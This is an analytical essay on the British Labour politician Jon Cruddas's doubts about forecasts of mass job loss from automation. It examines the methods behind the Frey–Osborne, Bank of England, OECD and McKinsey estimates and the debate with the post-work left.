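# Jon Cruddas's scepticism about forecasts of mass job loss from automation

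## Jon Cruddas and the automation forecasts of the 2010s

Jon Cruddas is a British Labour politician who was MP for Dagenham, in east London, from 2001 to 2024. Since 2014 he has publicly doubted forecasts that automation and artificial intelligence will eliminate a large share of jobs. He came to the question through the study of workplaces, as he recounts in *The Labour Party and the Future of Work I*, which takes the form of an interview (Pitts and Cruddas, 2021). His doctorate, which he finished at the University of Warwick in 1991, was on value theory (the Marxist debate over how labour creates economic value) and the reorganisation of workplace relations. He worked on employment law for the Labour Party from late 1989, and after the 1997 election he became Tony Blair's deputy political secretary, handling the minimum wage and the law on trade union recognition. Ford, which had built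 cars in Dagenham since 1931, stopped in 2002, the year after Cruddas was elected, but continued to make engines there. Cruddas coordinated Labour's policy under Ed Miliband from 2012 to 2015. His book *The Dignity of Labour* (2021) argues that the left should build its politics around work instead of counting on technology to abolish it.

Cruddas disputes forecasts of technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness that sets in when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. John Maynard Keynes gave this worry its best-known statement in the early 1930s, though Spencer (2018), in *Fear and hope in an age of mass automation*, points out that Keynes expected the problem to pass and looked forward to a 15-hour working week by 2030. The forecasts of the 2010s added a numerical estimate of the threat.

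### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

*The Future of Employment*, by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the Oxford machine learning specialist Michael Osborne, put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Most people who repeated the figure probably never looked at how it was calculated, although the method is easy enough to follow and matters a good deal.

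Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves, partly in free text and partly in standard ratings. They merged its 903 entries to match the official employment statistics and dropped those without data, which left 702 occupations covering about 138 million jobs.

Frey and Osborne next labelled 70 occupations by hand, working with a group of machine learning researchers and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They read each occupation's description and gave it a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do every task in the job, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. The rest of the study extends these labels to the other 632 occupations.

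To make the extension they needed something measurable, and they took it from a theory about what machines find hard. They named three such "bottlenecks" and picked nine O\*NET ratings to stand for them:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job means working in cramped spaces
- creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

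The ratings have concrete anchors. On manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low and open-heart surgery is high.

A statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier then learned how the nine ratings, $x$, go with the hand labels. It fits a function $f(x)$ that runs high near occupations with a 1 and low near occupations with a 0, and it turns the result into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x)}}$$

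An $f$ of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an $f$ of 2 gives about 0.88. The function can be nonlinear, so one rating may have little effect until another is large. For an occupation unlike any of the seventy, the probability moves towards 0.5, which favours neither outcome. Frey and Osborne ran the model on all 702 occupations, including the seventy, because they accepted that some of their own labels might be wrong.

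Frey and Osborne also tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for a hundred random splits. It scored 0.894 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. That is a good score, but it shows only that the labels, which are the researchers' own opinions, are consistent with the nine ratings. The test can't check whether the labels are right, because the data contain no record of occupations that machines had actually taken over. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that one can judge this only after the event.

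The last step classes occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk. By this measure, 47% of employment is at high risk, 19% at medium and 33% at low. Most jobs in transport, office support and factory production are high risk, as are cashiers and telemarketers. Managers, teachers, health professionals and artists are mostly low risk, and worse-paid occupations generally score higher. The estimate is occupation-based because every job in an occupation gets the same score.

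"The Future of Employment" describes the 47% as "jobs at risk", meaning jobs that appear technically possible to automate over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". Its section on limitations states: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." The estimate leaves out future wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. It also leaves out new jobs, because it takes the mix of occupations in 2010 as fixed and considers only what machines could replace within it.

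Other passages are much less guarded. Frey and Osborne suggest reading the probability scale as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations automated relatively soon, and they describe a first wave in which most transport, office and production workers are "likely to be substituted by computer capital". So the journalists and politicians who took 47% for a forecast ignored the caveats, but their reading had some basis in the paper.

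### Fifteen million British jobs

Liam Kennedy, reviewing Frey's later book *The Technology Trap* for an LSE blog, wrote that the 2013 paper had "turbo-charged" the debate on automation. In the book, Frey argues that whether workers lose out to robots depends on who has political power, a view close to Cruddas's. The decisive moment in Britain came on 12 November 2015, when Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, told the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, that up to 15 million UK jobs could be at risk of automation (Haldane 2015, *Labour's share*). The *Independent* reported the story on its website that evening and attributed the figure to calculations by the Bank (Chu 2015, *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England*).

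The Bank's staff calculated the 15 million figure by matching Frey and Osborne's American probabilities to British occupations. As far as the speech shows, nobody reassessed what a British clerk or machine operator does. The 15 million therefore isn't independent evidence alongside the 47%, since both are based on the same seventy labels. The Oxford paper, *The future of employment*, was then still under review at the journal that put it online the following September (Frey and Osborne, 2016).

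The Bank also counted jobs differently from Frey and Osborne, who included every job in an occupation above their cut-off and none in those below it. The Bank multiplied each occupation's probability of automation by the number of people in it and added up the results. An occupation with 1,000 workers and a probability of 0.4 would therefore add 400 jobs to the Bank's total but none to Frey and Osborne's high-risk total.

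This changes the headline figure. Haldane's table puts only 35% of UK employment at high risk, defined as a probability of automation above 66%. In the same speech he gave unemployment as 1.8 million people, or 5.3%, which implies about 32 million in work. On that basis, roughly 11 million jobs were at high risk. The American figures differ in the same way. Haldane's method gives 80 million US jobs, while 47% of the 138 million in the Oxford data is about 65 million, though the comparison is rough because the years differ. Eleven million would probably still have made the front page, but it counts only the jobs at high risk, which is not what Haldane's headline figure measured.

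Haldane presented the estimate more cautiously than the coverage did. He called it "broad brush" and said that projections of this kind "may be far too pessimistic". Much of the speech supports this point with history. About 50% of the British population was in work in 2015, close to the level in the early nineteenth century, after two hundred years of labour-saving machines. The Bank of England's *Labour's Share* (2015), the press release for the speech, omits the 15 million figure and mentions only "many millions" of jobs over several decades.

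Two groups that otherwise had little in common believed figures like these. Spencer describes one group of writers who feared mass unemployment and greater inequality, and another who welcomed the end of work. The second group is the post-work left, which wants automation to free people from paid work, often with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone whether or not they work. Cruddas disagreed with both groups and complained, among other things, that the estimates they relied on were contested.

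### Scoring tasks instead of occupations

The forecasts were contested by the following summer at the latest. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. National estimates ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The 9% figure represents the three authors' views, in a working paper the OECD commissioned, though people usually call it "the OECD's figure".

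Arntz and colleagues objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks an automation risk score of 98%, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of these clerks worked with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a score of 92%, but only 4% of them worked with neither.

So they made a task-based estimate, which looks at what individual workers do and lets jobs within an occupation score differently. They used an OECD survey that asks adults about their tasks at work. For the American respondents, they estimated how the Frey and Osborne score varies with a worker's tasks and with characteristics such as education, pay and firm size. The survey gives occupations only in broad groups, so each worker matched several possible scores, and a repeated calculation gave more weight to the scores that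 best fitted the worker's answers. They used the resulting formula to give every worker in every country a personal score, and kept the 70% cut-off.

The 9% figure starts from the Oxford scores and distributes them differently, so it is not an independent estimate of what machines can do. Nor are most of the other 91% necessarily safe. When Arntz and colleagues let tasks vary, scores moved from both extremes towards the middle, and a worker whose score drops from 95% to 65% no longer counts as high-risk but is still fairly exposed. A later OECD working paper placed many jobs in that middle range. It put 32% of jobs across 32 countries between 50% and 70%, and another 14% above the 70% line, according to a press report that beSpacific reposted.

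The consultancy McKinsey produced the smallest of the well-known figures, but it is a percentage of occupations, whereas the other studies give percentages of jobs. In *A Future That Works* (2017), McKinsey's research institute broke occupations down into about 2,000 work activities and assessed which of them existing technology could perform. It found that fewer than 5% of occupations were fully automatable, meaning that technology could perform every activity in them. It also found that about half of all working time went on activities that technology could in principle take over, so both optimists and pessimists could cite the report accurately.

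Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers, and the occupation scores 98%. Scoring each bookkeeper's tasks instead gives 85% for the 30 who enter invoices all week, 60% for the 45 who divide their time between the ledgers and chasing clients, and 30% for the 25 who mostly discuss finances with business owners.

Frey and Osborne's rule puts all 100 bookkeeping jobs at risk, because the occupation scores above the cut-off. The Bank of England's rule gives 98, and a task-based estimate with the 70% cut-off gives 30. Applying the Bank's multiplication to the individual scores instead gives 60, so the choice between a cut-off and an average matters here almost as much as the choice between occupations and tasks. McKinsey's strictest measure counts none of the jobs, because part of the work still needs a person.

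None of these figures is a count of redundancies. Arntz and colleagues stress this even about their own low figure, and their reasons also apply to the invented town. Firms may take years to buy the software, or find that it costs more than it saves. The 30 invoice clerks may move to dealing with clients once the software arrives. And if bookkeeping gets cheaper, businesses may want more of it, or spend the savings on something that employs people elsewhere.

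## His objections to the numbers, 2014 to 2020

In 2014 Cruddas still sounded rather like the people he would later criticise. In *The Politics Of Radical Hope* (Cruddas 2014), a speech to the Royal Society of Arts in London that July, he said technological change was causing more disruption than at any time since the industrial revolution, and that digital technology was "unseating whole industries and workforces". But he gave no figures and didn't predict that work would run out. Much of what he described had already happened, such as the loss of skilled industrial jobs and the spread of insecure, badly paid ones. He was also positive about some of the changes and praised the online marketplace Etsy for opening world markets to small traders. Theo Blackwell, a Camden councillor who welcomed the speech in LabourList's *Cruddas’s message is clear*, called its stance "unashamedly futurist".

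In 2014 Cruddas doubted that technology would settle the country's future by itself. He told the Society that politics would decide it. That November, in *Jon Cruddas MP’s speech about building a digital state* (2014), he told the Institute for Government, a think tank, that "it is how we harness technology that matters". He kept this view, but changed his opinion of the job numbers.

### A range without a source

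Four years later, in an August article for the website UnHerd, *The inhuman politics of artificial intelligence*, Cruddas (2018) wrote that estimates of the share of UK jobs that AI and related technologies could replace over two decades "tend to range from 22% to 40%". He named no source for these figures and raised no objection to them.

The numbers probably come from Future Advocacy, a think tank that published an estimate for each constituency in Great Britain in October 2017. Tech Monitor correctly reported that the share of jobs at high risk by the early 2030s varied from 22% to 39% between constituencies. Workplace Insight (2017) gave 40% for Hayes and Harlington, which contains Heathrow airport, and noted that Future Advocacy had relied on a single study by the accountancy firm PwC. Left Foot Forward's *Here's how automation will take up to 40 per cent* presented the constituency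 range as a national one, "between 20 and 40 per cent of UK jobs".

If Cruddas got his range this way, it ran from the least to the most exposed places in a single estimate, rather than across different estimates. Future Advocacy's *Automation and Britain’s New Political Landscape* (2020) again mapped the percentages seat by seat, and LabourList's *32% of jobs in ‘red wall’ seats at risk of automation* (2020) gave the think tank's national figure as 30%.

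In the same UnHerd article, Cruddas warned that politicians can't evaluate what developers tell them, which leaves them open to "apocalyptic or techno-utopian narratives". He doesn't seem to have applied the warning to his own opening statistic. David Wood, a futurist who disagreed with most of the article, wrote in *AI should herald not an inhuman politics, but a “prohuman” politics* that he shared Cruddas's view of AI displacing workers as a serious problem. That was a reasonable reading of the article.

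### The speech of November 2020

In a Westminster Hall debate on the future of work on 19 November 2020, Cruddas told MPs that "the data is pretty unreliable". Parallel Parliament's *Jon Cruddas debates involving the Department for Work and Pensions* (2020), an unofficial reprint of Hansard, contains the text. He didn't mention the figures he had used two years before or explain why he had stopped trusting such estimates. He repeated the objections in *The robots are not coming*, a later article in the magazine Chartist, while defending his 2021 book, but didn't explain the change there either.

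The likeliest influence is a literature review from Cardiff University, *The Prospects for Skills and Employment in an Age of Digital Disruption* (Brown, Lloyd and Souto-Otero, 2018), published that November, three months after the UnHerd article. Cruddas called it thorough, and most of the figures in his speech appear in it. The review advised policymakers to treat research on automation and jobs with caution. It found that the forecasts rely overwhelmingly on the judgement of technical experts, who tend to overrate new technology, and that few forecasters allow for new jobs or say clearly when the old ones will go. It criticised a Commons committee more harshly than Frey and Osborne at Oxford, who had at least explained their method. The committee had repeated a claim that 65% of children starting primary school would do jobs that don't yet exist, and the reviewers couldn't trace its source.

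Cruddas quoted Brown and colleagues' remark that most studies ignore the "economic and social factors" that encourage or deter firms from replacing workers, and added, "In other words, politics." But not all of these factors are political. One is what a machine costs, and Brown and colleagues quote the head of a robotics industry body who says that firms automate only when it pays. Governments can tax or subsidise machines, but they don't decide how cheaply engineers can build them.

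He also left out the part of the review on how robots had already affected employment. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, and estimated that each additional industrial robot eliminated 5.6 jobs, after counting jobs gained elsewhere. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels looked at 17 countries over much the same years and found no significant effect on total hours worked, though there was some sign that low- and middle-skilled workers lost hours. Brown and colleagues thought the data in such studies was dated, and they distrusted inferences about employment drawn from investment in technology. Still, these studies were based on what had already happened, so Cruddas, who objected to conjecture, had good reason to mention them.

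Cruddas began his case with Keynes, to show that alarms about technology are old. Keynes's 15-hour week was still far off in 2020, but it was a forecast of leisure. According to IPPR's *Keynes and our grandchildren* (2014), he thought that technology and rising wealth could provide enough for everybody, as long as there were no unforeseen wars and the population didn't grow too fast. The long working week shows that people don't necessarily work much less as they get richer, but it is weak evidence about whether machines can put people out of work. A better example was Harold Wilson's 1963 claim that technical change was greater than in the whole industrial revolution, which Cruddas quoted in the November 2014 speech. He then said that the disruption of his own day was greater than Wilson could have imagined.

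Cruddas's complaint that many of the most threatening estimates go back to one source, Frey and Osborne's paper, is well supported. The Bank of England's figure of 15 million jobs goes back to it, and Brown and colleagues list other researchers who applied the same approach to Finland (35% of jobs) and Europe (between 40% and 60%). But the OECD working paper's 9%, which Cruddas quoted with approval, has the same origin, so if the seventy hand labels are unreliable, that figure is doubtful too.

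He also confused American and British figures. Early in the speech he correctly described the Oxford paper as a study of American jobs, but a few minutes later he said it had found that up to half of British jobs were under threat. Frey and Osborne's British estimate, made with the consultancy Deloitte in 2014, was 35%. The figure of half for Britain comes from the Bank's estimate of 15 million jobs.

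Cruddas contrasted McKinsey's 5% with Frey and Osborne's half to show that "wildly different estimates co-exist". Both could be right, because McKinsey was counting fully automatable occupations and Frey and Osborne were counting jobs. He then cited McKinsey's estimate, from a report he had read about that morning, that half of all work activities could be automated by 2055, give or take twenty years. The 5% appears to come from the same report, judging by the summary in Brown and colleagues. McKinsey saw no conflict between its two numbers, since it expected many more occupations to change than to disappear.

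The 9% and 47% figures conflict, because both estimate the share of American jobs with a more than 70% chance of being automated. Cruddas reasonably concluded that the evidence was "at best inconclusive" and asked for caution, but inconclusive evidence doesn't show that the losses will be small. Someone who had no idea which study to believe and averaged the two figures would put 28% of jobs at risk, and would probably want a plan for job losses.

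Cruddas tended to quote findings that pointed to lower job losses. He repeated the conclusion of Arntz and colleagues that automation is unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, but not their next sentence, in which they expect workers with few qualifications to bear the brunt of the adjustment. From the Trades Union Congress (TUC) he took an estimate that 10% to 30% of jobs were at risk and the suggestion that new occupations would probably replace them. The TUC had gone on to say that a significant number of current jobs were liable to go and that policymakers must plan for it. By the time of the Chartist article, Cruddas had moved from "inconclusive" to "very little evidence" that the robots were coming, a stronger claim that disagreement among forecasters can't support.

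Cruddas was right that the Oxford paper leaves out new jobs. He could have added that British employment had grown since its publication. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Adopt adapt and improve* (2022), the working-age employment rate rose every year from 2013 until the pandemic and reached 76.3% in early 2020, whereas it had tended to peak at about 73% in earlier decades. Frey and Osborne had made no forecast of total employment, so this doesn't refute them, but it is evidence against reading their 47% figure as a prediction of imminent mass job loss.

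Instead Cruddas cited a government White Paper that, he said, anticipated 1.8 million extra jobs "in the next 10 years". According to Brown and colleagues, the forecast covered 2014 to 2024, so more than half of that period had already passed. It also placed 70% of the new jobs in the occupations most likely to employ graduates, so they would be of little help to redundant machine operators.

Danny Kruger, the Conservative MP for Devizes, had argued earlier in the same debate that new jobs would not arrive in any significant number this time. He compared the telecoms company AT&T, which employed 750,000 people some fifty years earlier, with Google, which he said employed 55,000 (Parallel Parliament, 2020). The comparison is weak because a technology may create jobs in other firms. Kruger himself mentioned that the number of bank tellers rose after cash machines came in. His better argument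 was that earlier machines replaced manual labour and freed people for work that needed thought, whereas the new ones were replacing that work too. Cruddas didn't answer this. He named sectors where jobs might appear, including social care, leisure and telecommunications, but gave no estimate of how many.

Cruddas overstated the problem with timelines. He said that many of the studies have none, whereas the Cardiff reviewers had complained that the timelines were vague. The difference matters because Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" gave them until about 2033, so in 2020 it was too early to call them wrong. The McKinsey report, which Cruddas used as his example, also has a timeline, from 2035 to 2075, although a government can't plan much around a forty-year window. Brown and colleagues are still right that it matters greatly whether half of all occupations disappear or change in ten years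 or in thirty, and few of the forecasters they read had tried to say which.

### The hand car washes

Cruddas objected that forecasters underplay labour regulation, which can speed automation up or slow it down. As an example, he said that thousands of hand car washes had opened in Britain and the automatic ones had disappeared because a deregulated labour market allowed employers to exploit migrant workers. He called this "de-automation".

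Some car-washing machines remained in use. ERPEC News Live's *Eastern Europeans clean up in the UK* reports garage owners' claim that the number of machines had more than halved in 15 years. The claim came through the Petrol Retailers Association, whose members were losing customers to hand washes. When a parliamentary inquiry into hand car washes opened, the Association of Convenience Stores (ACS) said that over half of UK forecourts still had a car wash, usually an automatic one or a jet wash.

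Nobody knows how many hand car washes there were either. The usual estimate was 10,000 to 20,000, but DEFRA, the environment department, told the inquiry in June 2018 that it could not verify that figure. DEFRA found an official estimate of 12,000 employee jobs for vehicle valeters and cleaners. That would be about one per site at most, so either there were fewer sites than people thought or most of the workers were self-employed or off the books. In the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), the chairman of the Petrol Retailers Association admitted that the trade didn't know the number. A survey had found 59 hand car washes in Cardiff and 23 in Newport, which the surveyors had scaled up to a national estimate of 8,000 to 10,000.

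The evidence on wages is better. Ian Clark, a professor at Nottingham Business School, told the committee about 45 hand car washes that he and his colleague Trevor Colling had studied in two East Midlands cities. None paid the minimum wage, then £6.50 an hour, and the typical shortfall was around 15%, or roughly a pound an hour. In *Work in Britain’s Informal Economy*, Clark and Colling argue that employers deliberately hire vulnerable workers, usually migrants, to undercut competitors. The committee came to a similar view. It found that hand washes had spread as a cheaper alternative to machines and that breaches of labour law were widespread, according to the Institute of Employment Rights' *Serious injuries and illegally low pay rife at hand car washes* (2018).

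Cruddas had the mechanism broadly right, although "deregulated" is not quite accurate, because Britain had a minimum wage that the authorities weren't enforcing at these sites. Clark told the Environmental Audit Committee that only Britain and Ireland had hand car washes in significant numbers. He was "pretty sure" that officials in a German city would stop one within a day or two, under environmental rules if not employment ones. German garages can buy the same machines as British ones, so the contrast supports Cruddas, but it is one expert's impression. It also helped hand washes that they could set up on abandoned petrol stations and in pub car parks. The petrol retailers' chairman said that a canvas canopy needs no planning permission while a fixed machine does, though a councillor at the hearing doubted that this was the whole story.

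The car wash shows that underpaid workers can replace a machine that works well, so a job that could technically be automated isn't necessarily about to be. But one case can't show how often this happens. Washing cars by hand takes a hose, a patch of tarmac and very little training, and few of the office jobs on Frey and Osborne's list are like that.

The example is also awkward for Cruddas. If hand washing undercut the machines because the labour was illegally cheap, then enforcing the minimum wage, as he would surely want, would make the machines more attractive again. Politics would have decided the outcome, as he says, but there might be fewer jobs.

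But better enforcement doesn't necessarily bring the machines back. After the Modern Slavery Act of 2015 made large companies report on labour abuse in their supply chains, Tesco banned independent hand car washes from its car parks and brought in a contractor called Waves. Clark told the Environmental Audit Committee that Waves' staff seemed to have normal terms of employment. They still washed the cars by hand. The supermarkets' representative at the hearing said a legal wash has to charge about £6.40 to break even.

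## Technological determinism and the quality, control and meaning of work, 2016 to 2023

Cruddas worried about how the left uses forecasts of job losses, even accurate ones. In his Chartist article, he argued that waiting for the robots "writes the working class out of the script". If Labour expects machines to take over its traditional voters' jobs soon, it has little reason to improve those jobs, and eventually little reason to court the people in them. He believed these voters had noticed and were leaving. By his figures, 74% of Labour's members came from the professional middle class, and a recent YouGov poll had the Conservatives ahead by 52% to 27% among working-class voters.

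The poll shows that Labour had lost these voters, but not why. Brexit and Jeremy Corbyn's leadership are obvious rival explanations, and few people in Dagenham are likely to have read the books that Cruddas blames. To support the link between those books and the lost votes, he offered only "People know it – they feel it". He had better evidence that some on the left were rethinking whom the party was for. In *The Left's shameful silence over the degradation of work* (UnHerd, 2018), he quoted the claim by Paul Mason, the journalist who wrote *Postcapitalism*, that Labour's heartland "is now in the big cities", among salaried and educated workers.

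In *There's more to life than work!*, a review for the website Labour Hub, Mike Phipps flatly denied the book's claim that the left has a fashionable tendency to write off the working class. He argued that young Londoners voted for Corbyn because rents were high and many salaried jobs had become worse, and that this was class politics, not a culture war. The reviewer for Prospect likewise complained that Cruddas seemed to assume workers couldn't be urban, educated or young.

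Cruddas answered this charge in the last part of his interview with the academic Frederick Harry Pitts, *The Labour Party and the Future of Work III* (Pitts and Cruddas, 2021). He said that the young are of course workers, and that it was his opponents who had narrowed the left's base. The sentence he had quoted from Mason partly supports him. But Mason, replying to the book in the New Statesman in April 2021, called for an alliance of both groups of voters. He also pointed out that Corbyn's Labour had pledged to scrap anti-union laws and restore sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate pay for a whole industry, which suggests that the party had not given up on workers.

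### New Labour and the post-work left

In *The Dignity of Labour*, Cruddas (2021) urges the left to reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society and work will change. He finds this view in two opposing camps, Tony Blair's New Labour and the post-work left around Corbyn.

Cruddas made the comparison at least as early as 2016, in *A universal basic mistake*, a Prospect essay he wrote with Tom Kibasi, then director of the think tank IPPR. They wrote that from about 1994 New Labour's thinkers expected globalisation and smart technology to bring a "knowledge-based economy". Charles Leadbeater, a former adviser to Blair, said in 2000 that the real wealth-creating economy was "de-materialising". Networks of small firms dealing in ideas would replace the big employers, and the conflict between worker and boss would fade. A Labour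 government could therefore invest in education and treat employment regulation as a sop to the old economy.

Cruddas wrote in UnHerd that the Treasury reached much the same policy for different reasons. It expected globalisation to push real wages down and feared that regulation would price people out of work, so it topped up low pay with tax credits. He thought this let employers free ride.

A reader's chapter notes on the book, Principus' *Jon Cruddas*, record the evidence he set against the idea of a knowledge economy. Jobs grew mainly in traditional and often low-paid work, much of it done by women, and union membership fell from 31% of employees in 1997 to 27% in 2009. This is the best part of the comparison, because a Labour government had planned for a technological future that never reached most of its voters. That is a reason to distrust the next such forecast, though it could still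 be right.

The main post-work left texts Cruddas discusses are *Inventing the Future* (2015), by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, and Mason's *Postcapitalism*, published the same year. In *The humanist left must challenge the rise of cyborg socialism*, Cruddas (2018) accused this literature of leaving no room for struggle: "Sit back, relax and enjoy the ride". He was also alarmed that Srnicek and Williams denied there was any authentic human essence and looked forward to "cyborg augmentations". He argued that socialists had traditionally needed some idea of human nature to say what capitalism was doing to people.

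"Determinism" is hard to defend as a description of Srnicek and Williams. The cover of their book, *Inventing the Future*, tells readers to demand full automation, which would be unnecessary if it were inevitable. In IPPR's *The future isn't working*, they thought a shrinking number of good jobs more likely than mass unemployment, and said that nobody could predict the effects precisely. Helen Hester and Will Stronge (2020), who write from within the post-work camp, point out that *Inventing the Future* has a chapter on building the power to win its demands, and that two of its critics, Ana Dinerstein and Pitts, had conceded that it avoids determinism. Pitts is Cruddas's interviewer and ally. Hester and Stronge were answering Pitts and other academics, not Cruddas by name, but the point applies to him too.

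The charge fits Mason better. In his New Statesman reply he wrote that computers eliminate skilled work faster than they create it, and predicted that this would continue. He argued that earlier machines such as the linotype each needed a skilled operator, whereas blogging software doesn't. The Conservative MP Danny Kruger had said something similar in the Commons. Mason was hopeful that automation could break the link between work and wages, and so free people from depending on an employer, while unions kept fighting for decent jobs in the meantime. But he makes this outcome depend on a political movement, and only the job losses seem automatic in his account.

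A more cautious version of Cruddas's case still holds, and it doesn't require accusing anyone of determinism. He co-edited an issue of *Political Quarterly* on these ideas, and its introduction, *The Politics of Postcapitalism* (2020), concluded that the left would be unwise to stake too much on an optimistic view of the future when political conditions were against it.

### Marx's "Fragment on Machines"

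Cruddas believes the post-work left has also misread Marx. The dispute is over a few pages known as the "Fragment on Machines", from the notebooks Marx kept before he wrote *Capital*. A 2021 feature in the New Statesman quotes the key passage, in which Marx expects the growth of large-scale industry to make wealth "depend less on labour time". Italian Marxists took up the Fragment from the 1960s, thinking of the Turin car plants.

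The argument built on the passage is roughly that labour is the source of value, and that profit comes out of the value workers create. Because machines reduce the labour that goes into each product, capitalism has less and less value to draw on as automation spreads, and the working class shrinks. In Mason's version, the "engine of value creation" begins to stutter, and growth comes to rely on state borrowing and money creation.

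Cruddas objects to the inference that less labour in each product means less value overall. He calls this reading "Ricardian", after the economist David Ricardo, who held that a product's value came from the labour embodied in it. Marx, he argues, was more interested in abstract labour. Concrete labour is a particular activity, such as welding a car door. Abstract labour is what all such activities have in common once people sell their work for wages and the products for money, so that an hour of welding and an hour of care become comparable parts of society's total labour.

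Suppose robots cut the labour in a car from 100 hours to 20. Leaving aside the materials and the robots themselves, the car has a fifth of its former value on the embodied-labour reading, and if this happens everywhere, capitalism is in trouble. On Cruddas's reading, we first need to know what happened to the other 80 hours of labour. If the welders now drive vans and staff care homes for a wage, the working class is as big as before, though perhaps worse paid, and employers depend on it just as much.

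This is a good answer to anyone who infers the end of capitalism from a fall in factory employment. It doesn't show how many jobs machines will take, because software might one day drive the vans too, and the idea of abstract labour doesn't rule that out. Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate didn't use a theory of value.

Mason also made an argument that doesn't depend on the Fragment. He wrote that over forty years capitalists have learned to profit from mortgages, student loans, credit cards and personal data as well as from employment, so everyone who is "ripped off by the system" has an interest in change. Cruddas told Pitts a few weeks later that attacking rentiers was easy and left work out. This reply restates the disagreement more than it answers Mason's argument. Cruddas could have pointed to Mason's own remark that work is "still the basis of everything", since nobody can keep up a mortgage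 for long without a job.

### Flat productivity

Cruddas's simpler, economic argument is that if machines were replacing workers, output per hour worked ought to be rising, but in Britain it has barely risen since 2008, a problem known as the productivity puzzle. In *Just Working?*, a lecture in a series on theology and the common good, Cruddas (2023) put average productivity growth from 2008 to 2020 at 0.4% a year, and ranked Britain 31st of 35 OECD countries for growth in output per hour between 2008 and 2017. He also said that output per hour was no higher than before the financial crisis, which doesn't quite fit, since 0.4% a year for twelve years comes to about 5%.

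If the 15 million jobs in the Bank of England's estimate disappeared from a workforce of 32 million over, say, twenty years, and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by nearly 90%, or about 3.2% a year. Actual growth in output per hour was 0.4% a year, so by this rough comparison nothing on that scale was happening by 2020.

But the 0.4% is an average, and it describes the past. If a factory replaces its staff with robots and the former staff take jobs washing cars by hand, productivity jumps in the factory while the national average may hardly move. Srnicek and Williams had told IPPR to expect something close to this, with displaced workers crowding into worse jobs. Flat productivity is evidence that a workless economy has not arrived, but it is not evidence against their forecast. It also doesn't show what firms will do once the machines improve.

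Cruddas dislikes calling the standstill in productivity a "puzzle", a word he finds almost humorous for what he regards as a crisis of work. In *The Labour Party and the Future of Work II* (Pitts and Cruddas, 2021), he argued that the political class had believed in a productivity "miracle" under Margaret Thatcher and so couldn't see what was wrong. Britain shed over a million manufacturing jobs, and productivity rose for a time because output fell by less than employment. After that, he thinks, employers relied on cheap and intensively managed labour and had less reason to invest. The hand car washes fit this account well. The timing fits less well, because Thatcher's deregulation began in the early 1980s and productivity didn't stall until 2008.

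### Pay, security and "the boring stuff"

*Forget fantasies of "full automation"* (Prospect, March 2018) is Cruddas's review of *Hired*, by the journalist James Bloodworth. Bloodworth had spent six months in low-wage jobs in Britain, working in a warehouse and a call centre, as a care worker and as an Uber driver. Cruddas highlighted the insecurity, surveillance and underpayment, and a rented room with a cardboard partition. He liked Bloodworth's insistence on "the boring stuff", such as the length of toilet breaks and the rules for agency workers, and contrasted it with demands for "full automation and free money".

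One reporter's six months can't show how common such conditions are, and Cruddas gave no figures. In UnHerd he complained that politicians debate labour market statistics instead of the character of the work. That is a fair criticism of the automation forecasts, because an estimate of jobs at risk doesn't measure how bad a job has become for a warehouse worker who is still employed but timed by software all day. In the second interview, Pitts summarised the book as arguing that technology has mostly added to labour instead of replacing it, while making work more intense and worse in pay, skill and conditions.

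Srnicek and Williams would agree with much of this. They too expected managers to press people to work "harder, faster and longer". Cruddas differs from them on the remedy, because he wants to improve the jobs. His book ends with a Good Work Covenant of ten principles, including fair pay, autonomy and access to representation. In his 2023 lecture he was more specific, calling for a genuine living wage and sick pay, a review of who counts in law as an employee, a worker or a contractor, and stronger enforcement of minimum standards. He also proposed reviving the old fair wages resolution to extend union-negotiated terms to sectors without them.

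### A say over new technology

Cruddas takes his ideas about control from the Oxford School, a group of post-war academics that included Hugh Clegg and Allan Flanders. They believed in industrial relations pluralism, the view that employers and workers have different but legitimate interests and should settle their differences by collective bargaining. Their thinking shaped the Donovan Royal Commission, which in 1968 proposed extending bargaining and removing barriers to union recognition. Cruddas called for another royal commission on Donovan's fiftieth anniversary.

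He combines this with the study of the labour process, meaning how work is organised and controlled, and the conflict over that control. An employer who hires someone for eight hours doesn't know how much work will get done, or how well. Machinery is one way to control both. The American Marxist Harry Braverman, whom the book discusses, argued that managers used it to break up skilled jobs and take decisions away from the people doing them. If workers could bargain over the same machine, they might get a different result.

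Cruddas wants union recognition, wider collective bargaining and worker directors. In the second interview, Pitts calls this the "high road", and Cruddas accepts the label. Worker representatives would counterbalance shareholders, press for investment, and negotiate over new technology in each workplace. A firm that can't squeeze wages has to seek profit through better equipment and organisation. Pitts also quotes a passage from the book in which what raises productivity is also what people want from a job: "autonomy, influence and discretion over their labour".

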